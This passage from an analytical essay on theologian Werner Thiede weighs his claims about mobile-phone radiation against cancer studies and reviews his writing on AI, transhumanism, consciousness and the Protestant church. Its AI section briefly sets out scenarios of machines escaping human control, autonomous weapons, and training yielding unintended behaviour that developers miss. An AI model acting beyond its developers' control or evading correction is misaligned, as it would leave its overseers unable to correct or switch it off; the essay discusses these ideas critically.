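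The signatures show only that people are concerned, and recorded tumours can rise for other reasons, such as better scanning. Eckel's comparison is physically wrong, because radioactive radiation can break chemical bonds, while a single quantum of mobile radiation has hundreds of thousands of times too little energy to do so. The established effect of mobile radiation is heating. The limit for the public's whole-body exposure, 0.08 watts per kilogram, is a fiftieth of the level at which body temperature may rise by about one degree. Exposure also does not simply rise with the amount of data, since engineers can raise data rates with better coding and directed beams.

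The 2011 classification came from the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), whose 31 experts put radiofrequency fields in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", because the evidence was limited and they could not exclude chance or bias. In one large study, the heaviest users, who reported about half an hour of calls a day over ten years, had a 40 per cent higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. But regular users as a whole had a lower risk than other people in that study, which suggests a bias in the data. Thiede reported the classification correctly but drew stronger conclusions from it than it supports. IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not the size of the risk.

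The WHO later commissioned systematic reviews. One of them, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population* (Karipidis et al., 2024), combined 63 articles on humans. Compared with people who used mobile phones little or not at all, users had a relative risk of glioma of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. For tumours of the salivary glands, which include the parotid, the relative risk was 0.91. The reviewers also concluded, with moderate certainty, that transmitter masts probably do not increase the risk of childhood leukaemia.

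The animal evidence is less reassuring. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen et al., 2025) reviewed 52 studies and reported high certainty that exposure increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. Much of this evidence comes from an American study that exposed rats' whole bodies for nine hours a day at 1.5 to 6 watts per kilogram, roughly 19 to 75 times the public limit. An Italian study also found the heart tumours at much weaker exposures. These results are a good reason for further research, but they don't outweigh the human data on how phones affect people.

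Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection sees no proven harm to health below the legal limits, based partly on a national programme of more than 50 research projects between 2002 and 2008. It acknowledges some uncertainty about very long use and about children, and suggests headsets for people who want to reduce their exposure. Thiede was right that 5G arrived with little research on its highest frequencies, although the first 5G networks mostly used bands similar to those mobile phones already used.

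## Artificial intelligence and his exchanges with other theologians

In his 2019 Gießen lecture, Thiede presented artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several dangers of digitalization. On 6 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, he devoted about half of a long talk in Dessau to AI. An environmental magazine published the text as *Im Namen des Fortschritts* ("In the Name of Progress") (Thiede 2023).

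The other half is about transhumanism, the philosophy that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Thiede built his criticism on the German verb *aufheben*, which, as the philosopher Hegel pointed out, can mean to preserve, to lift up or to cancel. Transhumanists promise to preserve what is human and lift it higher, but Thiede argued that they end up cancelling it. He had made a similar objection to the cyborg in 2019. He also asked who would enjoy the promised freedom once the present human being was gone. The question is fair for uploaded minds but weaker against modest improvements, since a person with a better memory is still there. He distanced himself from conspiracy stories about transhumanism, which he said mostly lack sources. He had been less careful in Gießen, where he repeated the rumour about SkyNet.

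### From surveillance to loss of control

In 2019 Thiede saw AI primarily as an instrument of surveillance, and China was his main example. He said China was pushing AI further than anyone else, and he likened its planned scoring of citizens to the Schufa, the German credit-rating agency. He also quoted Hans-Peter Martin, a former member of the European Parliament, who expected China to extend its mixture of data control and authoritarian rule beyond its borders. China is a reasonable example, because its police use face recognition and data analysis on a large scale, most harshly against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But China has not introduced a single score for every citizen. Its authorities run a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes, much of which needs no AI.

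Thiede was already worried about control of autonomous weapons. He cited a 2017 appeal in which 116 company heads, including Elon Musk, asked the United Nations to add these weapons to its list of banned conventional weapons. He imagined an arms race in which machines receive more and more authority, until a decision on a nuclear first strike has to be made within seconds and without human conscience. His counterexample was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false in September 1983. Petrov's case is a strong argument for keeping a person in the chain of command, and it does not depend on the "superintelligence" indifferent to human welfare that Thiede mentioned in the same passage.

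Four years later, loss of control had become his main theme. Thiede called it *Automatonomie*, a blend of "automaton" and "autonomy". Self-learning systems process huge amounts of information so quickly and well that people trust them with more and more decisions, although nobody can see how they reach their results. He argued that each gain in the machines' autonomy reduces that of human beings. He expected the process to begin with better surveillance, continue with algorithms that steer and seduce people, and end with people submitting to the whole system. He granted that AI had brought enormous progress in medicine, administration and the military, although in 2019 he had used military AI as one of his three examples of the progress trap.

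The step from good performance to growing trust is plausible and doesn't depend on speculative technology. The next step is weaker because it treats autonomy as a fixed quantity divided between people and machines. Software that reads letters aloud, for example, makes a blind person more independent even though the machine is doing more.

Thiede doubted that laws could stop the process. He listed the regulatory efforts of spring 2023, including the European Union's plan to ban AI systems with unacceptable risks, and asked who would enforce such rules worldwide, look inside the black boxes, or stop hackers from tampering with programs for ethical behaviour. He argued that AI by its nature becomes more and more independent as it learns, and might eventually be unable to follow legal or ethical rules.

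He cited people who knew the technology to support his view. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google because of his misgivings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had written that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on earth. Thiede also cited an open letter signed by Musk and the historian Yuval Harari, but he overstated its demand. He wrote that the signatories wanted all laboratories to immediately interrupt the development of AI systems, whereas they had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

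Thiede does not discuss alignment in either text, meaning the technical work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend and checking that it does. His argument about rules needs that discussion. Learning does not make a system lawless, since developers choose what to reward in training, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended and that developers may fail to notice. Yudkowsky's warning rests on this problem, but Thiede quoted the prediction without the reasoning behind it. He came closest when he asked which ethics should govern algorithms and how countries could agree on one, but those questions concern choosing values rather than building them into a machine.

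In reply to Yudkowsky, Thiede wrote that even if AI gained supremacy over the planet, this need not be the absolute end, because Christians expect the final victory of God's kingdom. He conceded that this was a matter of faith, but added that people can at most *believe* in the goodness of AI too. The comparison doesn't quite hold, because engineers can test an AI system and observe its behavior, however imperfectly, and nobody can do that with the kingdom of God.

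### Whether people take machines for minds

In Gießen, Thiede followed the neurologist Todd Feinberg in considering it certain that humanity would never ascribe consciousness to even the most advanced computer. He used this to argue against the hope of saving a human soul on a hard disk. Feinberg's remark came from an anthology that Thiede cited in a 2008 German edition, published long before computers could hold a fluent conversation.

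Feinberg's forecast about people has turned out badly. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have experiences, and about two thirds thought it at least slightly possible. That is a low threshold, and most of these people probably don't think of a chatbot as they think of a neighbour, but so many exceptions are hard to reconcile with Feinberg's "never".

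Thiede himself gave further exceptions in his Dessau talk. He reported that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson had regarded AI as conscious, in some sense, as early as 2017, while denying that it could have feelings. He also mentioned Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee who believed that an AI could have a personality and a soul. According to Thiede, Lemoine, "like many contemporaries", had fallen for a simulation. He called the simulated humanity of robots a refined lie that people, as social beings, believe too easily. This view of users is more realistic than Feinberg's and nearly its opposite, but Thiede did not mention that he had once endorsed Feinberg's forecast.

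Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether people believe it is. Thiede's answer became firmer over time. In 2019 he called the question disputed among philosophers and engineers, and added only that an artificial "self" would hardly be comparable with a human one, which consists of body and soul. In 2023 he ruled out machine consciousness, saying that no combination of zeros and ones, or of artificial neurons, could produce the human mind.

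His main philosophical support was a thought experiment by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who imagined a thinking, feeling machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside, as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only cells acting on one another, but people do perceive. Leibniz accepted this and concluded that perception must belong to something simple and immaterial. Thiede can agree because he believes in the soul. For readers who don't, the thought experiment shows how puzzling consciousness is in general but gives them no reason to deny it to computers in particular.

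Thiede then contrasted AI with what he called the intelligence of the soul. He wrote that AI has no unconscious and no heart, and that it knows nothing of its own death or of eternity. In a pun on *rechnen*, which means both "to calculate" and "to reckon with", he said that AI calculates extremely fast but does not seriously reckon with God. He had granted in 2019 that AI might act faster than people and perhaps more creatively, but he held that intelligence in the full sense belongs to a person who is responsible to others and to God. A secular reader could accept much of this and still ask why a machine could never have such intelligence.

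In this passage Thiede wrote that philosophy and religion had always known of the immortality of the soul, a surprising claim from an expert on the resurrection. It seems inconsistent with his books of the 1990s, in which he based hope on God alone. The two ideas can be reconciled if God keeps the soul in existence, but he did not explain this in the talk.

### Two surveys of the literature

Thiede drew much of this material from his reading for *Theologische Rundschau*, a journal in which theologians report on recent books in their field. His first survey takes up 57 pages of the 2019 volume, which came out in February 2020. The abstract lists seven groups of books: insiders' views of information technology, philosophy, journalism, medicine and psychology, economy versus ecology, dystopian novels, and theology. The list of books opens with three by Yvonne Hofstetter, a German writer on AI,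 democracy and war, followed by works by well-known critics of the internet industry such as Andrew Keen, Jaron Lanier and Evgeny Morozov.

Thiede thought that fellow theologians who criticised digitalization often relied on outdated questions, which were usually misdirected or badly put as well. He also accused the government of ignoring the many critical books on the subject, almost with disdain.

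The sequel, *Riskante digitale Transformation* (Thiede 2022), is 50% longer, at 86 pages. This time Thiede covered enthusiastic books as well as critical ones. The first half deals with work from outside theology: economics, the legal aspects of AI, criticism from the humanities and natural sciences, philosophy, and anthroposophy. The legal titles include a volume on AI and its challenges for lawyers, edited by Hans-Georg Dederer and Yu-Cheol Shin. The second half covers theology and religious studies, including books he considered more or less uncritical.

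The section on anthroposophy is striking because Thiede had argued against Rudolf Steiner in the 1990s. The books include a collection on transhumanism, edited by Ariane Eichenberg and Christiane Haid, from the publishing house of the Goetheanum, the movement's headquarters in Switzerland. Thiede quoted Haid with approval in Dessau, and in a footnote he cited his own article on the abolition of cash from the anthroposophical magazine *Die Drei*. He could do this without accepting Steiner's view of Christ, but in the fight against digitalization he had evidently found allies among people whose beliefs he once examined as a church expert.

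The surveys are a useful guide to books scattered across many disciplines, but they are less useful as a measure of opinion. For the first survey, Thiede chose books critical of digitalization, and then was surprised that politicians ignored so much criticism. Readers can learn little from sixty hostile books about how many favourable ones there were, or which side had the better evidence. Thiede was also judging rivals in a dispute on which he had already published several books.

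Thiede drew on his reading for the surveys in his later work. In the Dessau talk he quoted the political scientist Ulrike Guérot four times, from a 75-page essay he had included in the second survey. By then his charge against politicians also needed revising, since he reported in the same talk that committees of the European Parliament wanted to ban face recognition in public places and that the German research ministry was funding ten projects on AI and disinformation.

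### The quarrel with his own church

Thiede was equally impatient with the EKD. The biographical note printed with the Dessau talk lists a post in church journalism, as editor-in-chief of a Bavarian Protestant weekly in Rothenburg. In Gießen, Thiede complained that the EKD's synod, its parliament, had willingly joined the digital revolution at its autumn meeting in 2018. He traced this to a liberal Protestantism that in his view dominates the theological faculties, believes in progress on principle and treats talk of catastrophe as a kind of heresy. He said the church had a watchman's duty and should give much clearer warnings.

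Thiede took one piece of evidence from a 2014 EKD text that spoke of trusting in God's company "also in the digital society". He read this phrase as misplaced trust in technology, which is uncharitable because the words express trust in God.

The EKD set out its reasons most fully in *Freiheit digital*, a 2021 memorandum that applies the Ten Commandments to digital change. It treats the commandments as guidance for using freedom responsibly, on the assumption that people can still shape the technology. If that assumption is right, a church that withdraws from digital life gives up its chance to influence it. Thiede thinks the progress trap is already closing and that trying to shape the technology from within mostly means going along with it.

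Church leaders were also more critical than he suggested, as his own footnotes show. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the Bavarian bishop who then chaired the EKD's council, said in 2018 that enthusiasts for progress seldom mention the harm to others, or that often only a few people benefit. Bishops of both large churches had warned about the further development of AI, and Thiede's only comment was that the warnings had probably come much too late.

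Thiede also had a smaller disagreement with Bedford-Strohm over whether a pastor should baptize a robot that asked for it. Thiede thought the answer was obviously no, since a soulless machine could neither receive God's love nor return it. He supposed that God would judge the people who had helped to bring such machines about, rather than the machines themselves, so people could not shift the blame to an algorithm.

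Despite his quarrel with the EKD, Thiede had relatively friendly relations with Wolfgang Huber, an earlier chairman of its council. In *Menschen, Götter und Maschinen*, his 2022 book on the ethics of digitalization, Huber proposed the term "digital intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Thiede found the distinction helpful because it keeps the difference between people and machines in view. Huber wants to avoid both euphoria and visions of doom. He insists that even the most powerful computers are machines that people develop, operate and can unplug if necessary, and he looks for ethical principles on which lawmakers, companies and users could agree. Thiede, however, expects self-learning systems to escape such principles. They disagree largely about whether people will remain able to correct or switch off the systems they build, a factual question that theology cannot settle.

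The theologian Thorsten Moos starts from much the same premise as Thiede but develops a different kind of ethics. His central test in *Digitaler Animismus* (Moos 2021) is whether dealings between people and machines degrade human beings or damage their standing as subjects. He bases this test on a Christian idea of personhood and freedom, and applies it to self-driving cars, expert systems for professionals and humanoid robots. Someone using it can approve one use of AI and reject another. Thiede also appeals to dignity, but mostly against digitalization as a whole, which gives a hospital or a parish little help in choosing between two systems.

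### Reviews and a Festschrift

Few replies from other theologians are on record. Hans Schwarz (2023) reviewed the pamphlet *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung* four years after it appeared, in *Umwelt – Medizin – Gesellschaft*, a journal on the environment and medicine. Schwarz had taught systematic theology at Regensburg, where Thiede once held a post, and the journal had already printed articles by Thiede on digitalization and 5G, so the review is a poor guide to how the pamphlet was received by people who did not already share its concerns.

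No review by an unsympathetic reader has turned up, though critics may still have had answers to Thiede's arguments. National newspapers reviewed Küenzlen's book in the 1990s, but editors rarely send out short pamphlets from small political publishers for review. Opponents may also have thought that Thiede's claims about radiation were a matter for physicists and doctors. His case against digitalization seems to have received little of the hostile scrutiny that might have improved it.

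In 2025, the year he turned 70, Thiede received a Festschrift, a collection of essays in his honour. Dietz, Seubert and Schwarz (2025) edited the volume, *Digitale Realutopien und christliche Heilserwartung* ("Digital Real Utopias and the Christian Expectation of Salvation"). The title combines his later subject, digitalization, with his earlier one, eschatology, and *Heilserwartung* also appears in the subtitle of his 1991 book on the resurrection. The volume's length of 614 pages is good evidence that colleagues valued him enough to put a great deal of work into it.

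The Festschrift is weak evidence of Thiede's influence, because editors of such volumes invite people who are well disposed to the person being honoured, and contributors often submit whatever they are working on. Better evidence would be a church resolution that adopts his concept of the progress trap, or a book by a stranger who uses it to explain something new. For anyone looking for such evidence, the most useful part of the volume may be the 36-page bibliography of his writings that Dietz and colleagues printed at the end.
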